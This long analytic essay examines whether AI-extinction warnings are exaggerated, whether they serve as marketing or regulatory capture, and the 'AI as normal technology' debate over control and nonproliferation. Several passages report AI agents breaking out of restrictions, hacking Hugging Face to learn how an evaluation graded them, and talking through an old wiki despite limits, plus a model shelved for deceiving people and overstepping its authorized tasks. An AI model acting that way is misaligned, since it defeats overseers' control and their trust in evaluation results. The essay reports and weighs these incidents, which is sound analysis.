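No prominent AI-risk advocate appears to have openly defended claiming a higher risk than they believe. The closest to doing so is a commenter on *Keep chasing AI safety press coverage*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. The commenter, who describes himself as "a global health guy", accepts that "some details may be lost" if greater awareness of the danger does the most good, which is much weaker than defending invented numbers. On another forum, in a debate under the post *A dissent on honesty* about whether lying is sometimes the best policy, one participant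 gave the need to spread the truth about AI risk as a reason against lying.

The lack of defenders is better evidence of what advocates approve of than of what they do, because anyone who planned to deceive the public would be foolish to announce it. Outside AI, exaggeration has had at least one open defender, the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear weapons and developed what Munster and Sylvest call a "philosophy of exaggeration". He thought technology had opened a rift between humans and their world, and he exaggerated to cultivate the imagination that could counter it. But readers who know that a philosopher exaggerates on principle can allow for it, while readers of an inflated probability usually can't.

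Advocates complain far more about colleagues who say too little than about those who exaggerate. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, made the harshest version of this complaint in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They described people who privately wanted all progress toward AGI to stop but publicly supported weaker measures, because they feared that an extreme position would reduce their influence. They wrote that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention. They also said people should be honest even if honesty seems to increase the chance of doom. In their view, lies have more unintended consequences than the liar expects, and a leader who lies makes lying more acceptable for everyone else.

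They were criticizing understatement, but their reasons apply equally to an advocate who doubles a number to save lives. One commenter objected to their broad accusation of lying, saying that hiding a belief may be misleading but is not what most people mean by a lie. The commenter added that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that is more likely to pass, as long as they don't misstate their real preference. This seems right. A person can support a modest AI law without deceiving anyone, but can't honestly say the law would be enough if they believe it wouldn't be.

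The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, is blunt as a matter of policy. MIRI (2024) described its communications strategy as "simply telling the truth as we know it". MIRI argued that many people at other organizations agreed with it in private but watered down the message in public, that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message would motivate action as drastic as the worldwide halt to frontier AI development it wanted. It accepted that this bluntness would lead some people to dismiss it in the short term.

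MIRI's staff believe that misaligned AI smarter than humans will kill everyone, so they can give their honest opinion and still sound about as alarming as possible. A more moderate advocate, who puts the risk at 10% and watches MIRI get the headlines, is more tempted to exaggerate. But if the evidence supports a much lower risk than MIRI believes in, its message is hype even though nobody there is lying.

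Coxon also complained that the companies understate their fears. He wrote, in the thread that Marcus reproduced, that many executives express fear in private but "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". Hubinger's public reply supports the claim that people at Anthropic are afraid. It is weaker evidence that executives soften their words, since outsiders have no record of the private conversations to compare with the interviews.

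Nate Soares wanted advocates to speak boldly about AI danger without overstating their certainty. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) called many in his community "far too cowardly", especially in policy work. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. He recalled thinking that this would hurt the bill's chances of passing but improve the public conversation, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. In the discussion below the post, he said that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't. But he also thought that advocates who were torn between a 25% and a 90% chance of doom tended to sound vague when officials questioned them. He wanted them to say what they were sure of, which was that the race to superintelligence is reckless and should stop.

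One participant replied that he couldn't honestly do this. He argued that if the risk is about 25%, a movement to stop AI might make many possible futures worse, so he would have to specify what kind of stop he wanted. He compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would follow. The objection is a good one. Someone can say "This is reckless" sincerely and confidently whether they put the risk at 25% or 90%, but an official deciding how much to sacrifice for safety would want to know which figure the speaker means.

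Advocates who overstate or understate their views have to predict how other people will react. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, whose title refers to the range of ideas that the public treats as acceptable, questions whether anyone can do this reliably. An advocate who believes 10% but says 20%, expecting the audience to halve the figure, misleads the audience if it doesn't.

### Scenarios, worst cases and lost qualifiers

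Advocates can leave people with an exaggerated belief without stating a false number. Vivid scenarios can do this, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence has about a 33% chance. A reader absorbed in the story may well think it is more likely than that.

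Yet advocates who don't describe how AI might wipe out humanity are criticized for that too, as Coxon was by Jones and Marcus. Yudkowsky and Soares described it in their book, and Marcus found that part "weak" and "unconvincing", though he praised the book as a call to take AI risk seriously. A scenario at least gives critics specific steps to dispute. It is fair if the writer presents it as one possible path and says how likely the outcome is overall, since a flaw in one path doesn't rule out the others.

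Some writers describe their scenarios more timidly in discussion than in print. In one ending of "AI 2027", AI kills nearly all humans with a biological weapon and then hunts down the survivors with drones. A commenter under Soares's post complained that the scenario's authors often described this in interviews and discussions with phrases such as "it could move against humans". Someone who read the scenario and someone who heard those discussions could get quite different impressions of what the same people fear.

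Describing a worst case without its probability is harder to defend. "AI could kill everyone" is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in two, and a listener cannot tell which the speaker means. Leahy and Alfour's definition of lying covers such omissions, so it also applies to an advocate who believes the chance is very small but knowingly lets an audience think it is large. In a follow-up post, *On lies and liars*, one of them expressed disappointment with readers who had replied that lies of omission are not lies.

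Hubinger gave a number and presented it as his personal view. The Next Web added that such estimates of unprecedented events are not measurements, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero. Quoting the figure without this context can mislead readers by making a personal judgment look like a measurement.

Supporters and critics can also drop a speaker's qualifiers when they repeat or answer a claim. Coxon wrote that people in the labs believe AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus answered in a headline that AI "is not going to kill all humans by 2030". Coxon hadn't predicted that it would, and Marcus's headline is itself a confident prediction.

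Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, explained why the missing word matters. Predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards, or that they will wipe out humanity by the deadline. Each of these four predictions needs its own argument. He warned against simply multiplying guessed probabilities for the steps, because the uncertainties may be linked. He wanted editors to keep qualifiers in headlines and to say near the top of an article whether a claim comes from an experiment, an expert's forecast or a hypothetical scenario.

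Speakers are partly responsible too, because anyone who puts a date next to the word "kill" can guess what the headline will be. But if an advocate who believes the risk is 10% should say 20% because the audience will halve it, then by the same reasoning an advocate who expects the press to turn a possibility into a certainty should say less than 10%. Some people will read the original post and others only the headline, so no single false number can correct both groups' errors.

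## The charge that doom warnings sell AI

Advocates who never exaggerate can still be accused of advertising AI. The argument is that a technology that could end civilization must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors and customers will pay for that power. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, joked in Fortune that AI capable of wiping out civilization "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

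### From social media to superintelligence

Critics made this accusation about social media before they made it about AI. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. His definition, which Seymour quotes in Jacobin, is "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, the campaigner Tristan Harris had claimed that the designers of social media were giving two billion people thoughts they didn't intend to have. Vinsel pointed out that Harris had no evidence that designers could do this on purpose. The journalist Joseph Bernstein added that such fears help Facebook, because an advertiser would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Vinsel later discussed criti-hype on a Vice podcast, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

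In spring 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology panics, applied the same reasoning to AI in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. She called the frightening statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "AI Panic Marketing". She was harsher about people such as Yudkowsky, who had no AI to sell and, in her view, were selling the panic itself.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the fullest version of this accusation in *The AI Con* (2025), which describes AI as "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They call talk of p(doom) a "ruse" that keeps people in awe of the technology and distracts them from the harm it does every day. They accept that some who sign statements about extinction are genuinely concerned. But in a passage quoted in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, they write that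 others are "running" a con, either to win investment for their own companies, as they say Altman and Elon Musk are doing, or to win funding for their research centers.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a milder claim. He accepts that the risks may be real and the speakers honest, but thinks their warnings help sell AI, "intentional or not". Others accuse the companies of using fear to get rules that protect them from competition. A critic can be right that the speakers are insincere, that their warnings attract money, or that the resulting rules favor large companies, and still be wrong about the other two.

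Vinsel's word also presupposes an answer to the main question, because criticism is criti-hype only if the claims it accepts are inflated. Seymour does argue for his answer. He says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that people who fear superintelligence go from describing a model *as if* it had goals to treating those goals as real causes. But a system can do damage whether or not it has goals of its own, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. *“The AI Con” Con* also objects that Bender and Hanna's picture of what AI can do would have been accurate enough in 2020 but had not advanced since.

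### Marcus's argument from results

Marcus accepts that the insiders believe what they say. He defended Coxon against false stories about his career, and he treats the thread as good testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. He adds that OpenAI's chief scientist said something similar.

Marcus thinks the people he calls Doomers are "fabulous" at getting publicity, through two bestsellers, the pause letter and Coxon's thread. He thinks they are equally good at raising money, perhaps close to a billion dollars by now, but says none of the safety work they have sponsored has produced a demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem. He argues that a decade of their talk has instead made the frontier companies wealthier and more powerful, because venture capitalists invest billions more each time someone screams that AI will kill everyone. He considers the resulting concentration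 of power dangerous in itself. Marcus concludes that helping these companies grow could turn out to be "one of the worst things humanity has ever done", and he gives the Doomers a large share of the blame.

Advocates cannot answer this charge by proving that they are sincere. If Marcus is right, their warnings attract money for the technology they fear, so they have more reason than anyone to stop. But his argument depends on the claim that the warnings brought in the money, and the only support he offers is that the two coincided. The movement's failure to solve alignment is also weaker evidence than he suggests, since alignment may simply be hard and nobody outside the movement has solved it either.

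### Whether the speakers mean it

Few of the critics accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying. Seymour and Marcus don't doubt either man's good faith. The TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha, whose discussion with colleagues appears in 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), distinguished Coxon from executives who talk about risk, because Coxon lost his job over his view. The accusation of insincerity is more serious when made against the companies and the people who run them.

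The companies' ordinary conduct doesn't show whether they believe their warnings. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) reported that within two weeks that June, both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public. Despite the apparent hypocrisy, the companies use the risk to justify building AI, as Seymour explains: if conscientious people don't develop it, worse people will. A company that believed this would want the best models and a great deal of capital, and so would a company that cared only about profit. To tell them apart, an outsider has to look for sacrifices that a purely profit-seeking company would refuse to make.

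In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Giving up a launch is expensive, but the model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do, which customers don't want either. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode is decent evidence that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI, but it doesn't show much about whether its executives fear extinction.

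Anthropic's delay is more relevant because it concerned a model that did not exist yet. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

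Many people who share Amodei's fears were unimpressed. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that the group saw Amodei's proposal as a step in the right direction, but thought companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's position to a proposal to slow to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the proposed speed to 85 km/h.

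The 14-day wait may achieve more than the training delay, because it applies again with each new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the 14-day wait in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that it delayed superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait delayed it by only about four months, because researchers carry on with the previous frontier model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

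These estimates measure what the world gains from the delays, but judging Anthropic's sincerity requires knowing what the company gives up. Losing six weeks could hurt it badly in a close race, even if the delay gained humanity only two days. Outsiders don't know how much the delays would hurt Anthropic, and the only public clue suggests that investors weren't worried: Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors had much else in Amodei's essay to react to. But if announcing restraint raises the share price, even a cynical company would have a reason to announce it.

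Karpf (2026) had proposed a harder test two months earlier in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He observed that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the training delay. Postponing the sale would have been a much stronger signal of concern, though a company that believed it must keep up with less careful rivals would have been reluctant to give up the capital.

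Together, the delays make it somewhat more likely that the companies' leaders believe their own warnings. They are also what one would expect from people who are afraid, but not enough to risk losing the race. The cruder accusation that advocates and companies run a joint sales campaign is harder to believe, because Häggström and the AI Futures Project mocked Anthropic's restraint, and people in such a campaign would have praised it.

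### Whether the warnings bring in the money

Serazio points out that the pause letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But the letter came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which set off what KQED calls a "frenzy of promotion and investment". A successful product can attract investors and frighten researchers at the same time, so investment and warnings can rise together even if neither affects the other.

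Investment may also prompt warnings. It buys computing power, which makes models more capable and gives people more to fear. *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a loop in which investment on this scale both requires hype and compounds it. In Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI*, the technology critic Meredith Whittaker similarly says that the venture capital business model requires hype. If so, promises of cures and profits could provide that hype without warnings of extinction.

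Bender and Hanna's own history of the field supports this. In December 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students secretly auctioned their company. It had no product and only its name on its website, but it had a paper showing that deep learning worked. Microsoft, Google, DeepMind and China's Baidu all bid, and Hinton stopped the auction when Google's offer reached $44 million. Attendance at a leading research conference then grew from 1,354 in 2010 to 13,000 in 2019. In this account, a technical result and cheaper chips brought in the money years before the pause letter.

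Comparing companies with similar products, only some of which issue warnings, would give better evidence that warnings cause investment. If they do, the companies that issue them should raise more money, or raise it on better terms. Researchers could also look at share prices and funding rounds just after a warning that coincided with no product news. None of the critics offers such a comparison. Meta spent heavily on AI while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was likening doomism to an apocalyptic religion, which suggests that investment may not depend on warnings. But Meta could pay out of its own profits and had less need to persuade outside investors.

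A simpler approach is to ask investors. Peck (2026) did this for Axios two days after Coxon resigned, in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that the end of civilization doesn't come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that investors were focused on revenue, given how fast the companies had grown. He also described how fear might help sales. If AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy more of it to defend themselves, so the spending is no longer optional. This mechanism is more specific than Serazio's and plausible for cybersecurity. It makes less sense for extinction by a superintelligence that nobody can control, because buying another model would be no defense.

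Other investors thought the talk could do damage. Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some feared it would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute their shares. The investor Gavin Baker had complained in August that Amodei's warnings were feeding hostility to AI and opposition to data centers, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026). Amodei replied that the hostility was real but came mainly from a lack of trust. In October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, quoted Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei in a letter asking Anthropic to pause its share sale. He had little leverage, since the pension funds he oversees had about $7 million of their $325 billion indirectly in the company.

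Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, although the prospectus warned buyers of existential risk. The warning clearly didn't frighten many investors away, but these figures don't show whether it attracted any. Securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic was either confessing or advertising.

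The companies did not act as if public fear helped their business. Axios described the labs as "in full panic" over the public's dislike of AI and data centers even before Coxon's thread, and as worried that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI. This counts against the idea that frightening the public was a successful sales strategy. It counts less against the narrower claim about investors, because a statement that raises a company's valuation may also turn voters against it.

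Advertisements give another hint. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. In their advertising, companies mostly promise to save customers time. Exceptions include a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways, but that one treats the fear as a joke.

Marcus has a stronger case when he talks about the whole decade. Seymour, drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, writes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, to compete with Google's DeepMind. Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Without the fear, there might have been fewer companies at the frontier and perhaps less of a race. So the warnings probably helped create the companies that now alarm the advocates. But the success of ChatGPT and the revenue that followed better explain most of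 the money those companies have raised since.

### Rules that favor the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, used the term "regulatory capture" for the legislation that Amodei outlined in November.

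Regulatory capture could work through the cost of compliance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule requires a safety audit costing $5 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule, since it would lose almost nothing and face fewer competitors.

Sacks raised this worry in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, as a frontier system. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about fixed thresholds, because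 smaller companies can afford to cross them as computing gets cheaper. But legislators could fix this by raising the threshold over time or exempting companies with little revenue, so the objection applies to one clause, not to regulation in general.

The waiting period that Amodei wants would do little to keep startups out, because it would apply only to companies with frontier models. It might still help Anthropic against its nearest rivals, since none of the leaders could easily overtake the others if they all slowed down together. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei wants his proposals to bind every frontier company, and that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. But an honest advocate would also want the rules to bind every frontier company, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't.

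Critics on the left fear another kind of capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Amodei compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to the oversight of banks, and Karpf objects that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A company might profit either from rules strict enough to crush startups, which Sacks fears, or from rules too weak to restrain Anthropic, which Karpf fears. A legislator who tried to satisfy one of these critics could easily make the other's problem worse.

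Sacks told the companies to slow down if they were worried, without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, than on government approval. Liability is a sensible way to deal with many AI harms, but it only works if someone survives to sue, so it suits people who think extinction is very unlikely. Sacks seems to be one of them, since he told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

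The risk of capture is therefore a good reason for people outside the companies to write the rules, and for legislators to check who would bear the cost. It has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, because a company can use a real danger to get a rule that suits it.

### How much a motive should count

A speaker's interest matters because it makes a warning likely even when there is no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous. Suppose also that a disinterested expert would warn 80% of the time if the system were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 31%.

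Now suppose the expert owns shares that rise with every warning, and so would give one 90% of the time if the system were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't. The same warning should raise the estimate only to about 14%. If the expert would give the warning regardless of the facts, the estimate should stay at 10%. The motive can make the warning worthless as evidence, but it can't push the estimate below where it started. So critics can't infer that AI is safe from the fact that people profit from warning about it.

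The same reasoning applies to people who offer reassurance. LeCun worked for a company that sells advertising and builds AI, and Sacks comes from startup investing. Their interests give listeners a reason to discount what they say about the danger, but not to believe the opposite. Likewise, Weiss-Blatt's point about people who make a living from panic is a reason to give a nonprofit's testimony less weight, but it doesn't weaken the nonprofit's arguments.

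A speaker's motives are a reason to discount a claim only when listeners have to take it on trust. If a company's model attacks another company's computers, investigators can examine the records, and the motives of the person who first mentioned the attack no longer matter much. The TechCrunch editor Sean O'Kane thought the incidents of summer 2026 gave the impression that companies had not fully mastered their models, and didn't look like carefully packaged publicity. His colleague Kirsten Korosec's reply is compatible with this view. She said, in effect, that such stories can still show off a model's capability, since nobody worries about losing control of a weak one.

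### An objection from the critics' own side

Some critics of the AI industry think exposing hype, including the hype in doom warnings, is the wrong focus. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, agree that hype is common and that people should correct false claims. But they define hype as a promise that AI can do something it can't, so calling something hype is a technical criticism. They see AI as a set of political projects that can succeed even when the technology performs badly.

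One of Blix and Glimmer's examples is the US State Department's use of AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of people whose speech it dislikes. The system will certainly flag the wrong people, but if the aim is to make foreigners afraid to speak, the errors help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. They also argue that an employer can use AI to hold down pay even if the AI does worse work than the staff, as long as it is cheap enough to make them seem replaceable. They compare this to fast fashion, which took over much of the clothing market with products that fall apart. They accept Bender and Hanna's point that talk of automation is advertising, but they say it is aimed at investors and corporate customers, while workers hear it as a threat.

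Blix and Glimmer's argument weakens the sales-pitch accusation more than they intend. If a false promise to replace workers can depress wages, then proving the promise false doesn't protect anyone's pay. Likewise, proving that a doom warning helped Anthropic sell shares wouldn't establish what its models can do or who will control them. To answer those questions, Blix and Glimmer would look at surveillance and wages, while advocates would look at the models' test results.

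Blix and Glimmer may underrate what exposing hype can achieve. Officials who buy a surveillance system because they believe it is accurate might cancel the contract once they learn that it isn't. Voters who learn that a company helped write its own safety rules might demand different ones. But both examples require showing that a particular claim is false or a particular rule is bad, which takes more than showing who profits.

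## The charge that alarm distorts policy priorities

Even a warning that serves nobody's financial interests can lead a government to pass the wrong law or neglect a more urgent problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think that officials who expect superintelligence will try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, and that this would make society more vulnerable. Critics who focus on present harms argue instead that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from the harm AI does today, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. Nearly three weeks after Coxon resigned, Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public debate and policy conversations that month. By Sinha's count, this has happened at least once a year since the pause letter.

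A government could make either mistake without the other. It could restrict powerful models while prosecuting lenders whose algorithms discriminate, or it could ignore those lenders and leave the models unrestricted.

### Why a better model may change little at first

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough. They mean the title as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

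Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, because a new AI method has to pass through several stages before it changes how people live. After a laboratory invents the method, developers turn it into products. People then have to learn to use the products, and organizations and legislatures have to rearrange work and rewrite rules. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention does not speed up the others. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

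Skeptics think test scores lead people to forget the later stages. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recalling legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and measures little of a lawyer's practical work.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor added figures showing that people can have access to an AI tool and not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In a 2024 survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. But a barrier to use can also disappear quickly. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to switch to thinking automatically when needed, because users no longer had to choose them.

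### Control without alignment

Advocates usually treat control of advanced AI as a matter of alignment because they doubt that anyone could restrain a system much smarter than people. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which they say people have always gained by using tools, including AI. They would therefore limit what a system can do instead of relying on it to have the right goals.

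*AI as Normal Technology* lists many ways to do this, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that software has a given property. Another is the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that books travel would get access to a calendar and a limited budget, but not to the payroll. These limits contain the damage if the agent misbehaves, whatever the cause.

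Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that alignment can do much against misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot easily distinguish a salesman from a fraudster. Giving it a great deal of information about the user would help, but would create new security risks. They would put the main defenses where the attack arrives, which for a fraudulent email means spam filters and banks. In a World Bank presentation also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up the state of preparation for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

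The incidents of summer 2026 tested this confidence. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) described how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions or attacked a software repository. The AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan offered what they called a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

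Tighter permissions and better monitoring might well have stopped the agents, whatever they were trying to do, which fits the normal-technology view. But the agents belonged to one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world, and its controls failed. After that summer, the guide's claim that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" looks too optimistic.

### Restriction or resilience

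Someone who expects an uncontrollable superintelligence has reason to want very few organizations to hold powerful models, because each one adds a chance that something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call this policy nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, cyberattacks, or profit at others' expense. They argue that nonproliferation is a poor defense against such people. It gives a few companies and officials power that they may abuse, and it depends on a single barrier. If a dangerous model leaks, or someone finds a cheap way to train an equivalent, the rest of society will be unprepared.

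Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This often means making powerful AI more widely available, so that defenders have it too. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson agreed with them that AI's effects on jobs would be slow but thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary rules. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has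 demonstrated, burdens companies that did not directly cause them, or bypasses the normal processes of government. They want a stronger justification for measures that have more of these features.

Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI. The basic techniques are public, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by months. To keep capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license new releases and restrict open-weight models, and it might end up deciding what researchers can publish. It would need similar controls for later technologies.

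AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* agrees that AI has no counterpart to uranium but names computing chips as the closest equivalent. A single company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, which creates a bottleneck for training new models but not for copying ones that are already public. Kapoor and Narayanan consider US export controls on chips a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree.

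Skeptics also draw on earlier scares. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid many of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Automated tools for finding software flaws had outperformed unaided people for years, and because the tools were free, defenders could use them too.

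These precedents are better guides to hacking than to biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill a great many people and no one can issue a patch. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

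Their concessions bring them closer to the other side than the word "normal" suggests. They accept that attackers, unlike businesses, can use AI without slow organizational change. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they allow that restricting access may help briefly. They also admit that the US government is bad at the coordinated work that resilience needs. Later figures support that worry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a review of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found in other people's software. The review counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. If repairs lag this far behind discovery, delaying a powerful model's release could help defenders.

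Restrictions need not all concentrate power equally. In *Locked Down*, Leicht fears that the current drift will leave control of frontier AI with "the intelligence community or capricious political appointees". But Leicht thinks the security risks are real, and would divide authority over AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties.

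Until recently, many advocates weren't asking for anything like a licensing regime. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far concentrated on measures such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on labor. Kapoor and Narayanan also support transparency. But in September Amodei called for a slowdown, and in November he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government have the power to block risky training. This looks like the escalation Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted in May, but the break-outs happened in between, so the new demands may equally be a response to new evidence.

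### A reply from 2026

In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the labor market will probably still be recognizable in 2035, but rejects the inference that a technology must be normal because its effects arrive gradually. If hospitals and courts take decades to adopt AI, the delay reflects those institutions rather than the technology, and the eventual change could still be unlike any before it.

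The reply also disputes the claim that people who use AI will keep up with AI working alone. After losing to Deep Blue, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for two decades that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer. By about 2013, according to oliviahelens, the human no longer contributed anything. In the blogger's view, Narayanan and Kapoor hide the possibility that this will happen elsewhere by treating "human plus AI" as the unit of comparison, since any improvement in the AI then counts as a gain in human ability.

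Chess is only one case, but Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions about others. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On persuasion, oliviahelens cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 usually argued more persuasively than people when it had personal information about its opponents. Winning a debate is much easier than getting someone to act against their own interests, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the prediction is right.

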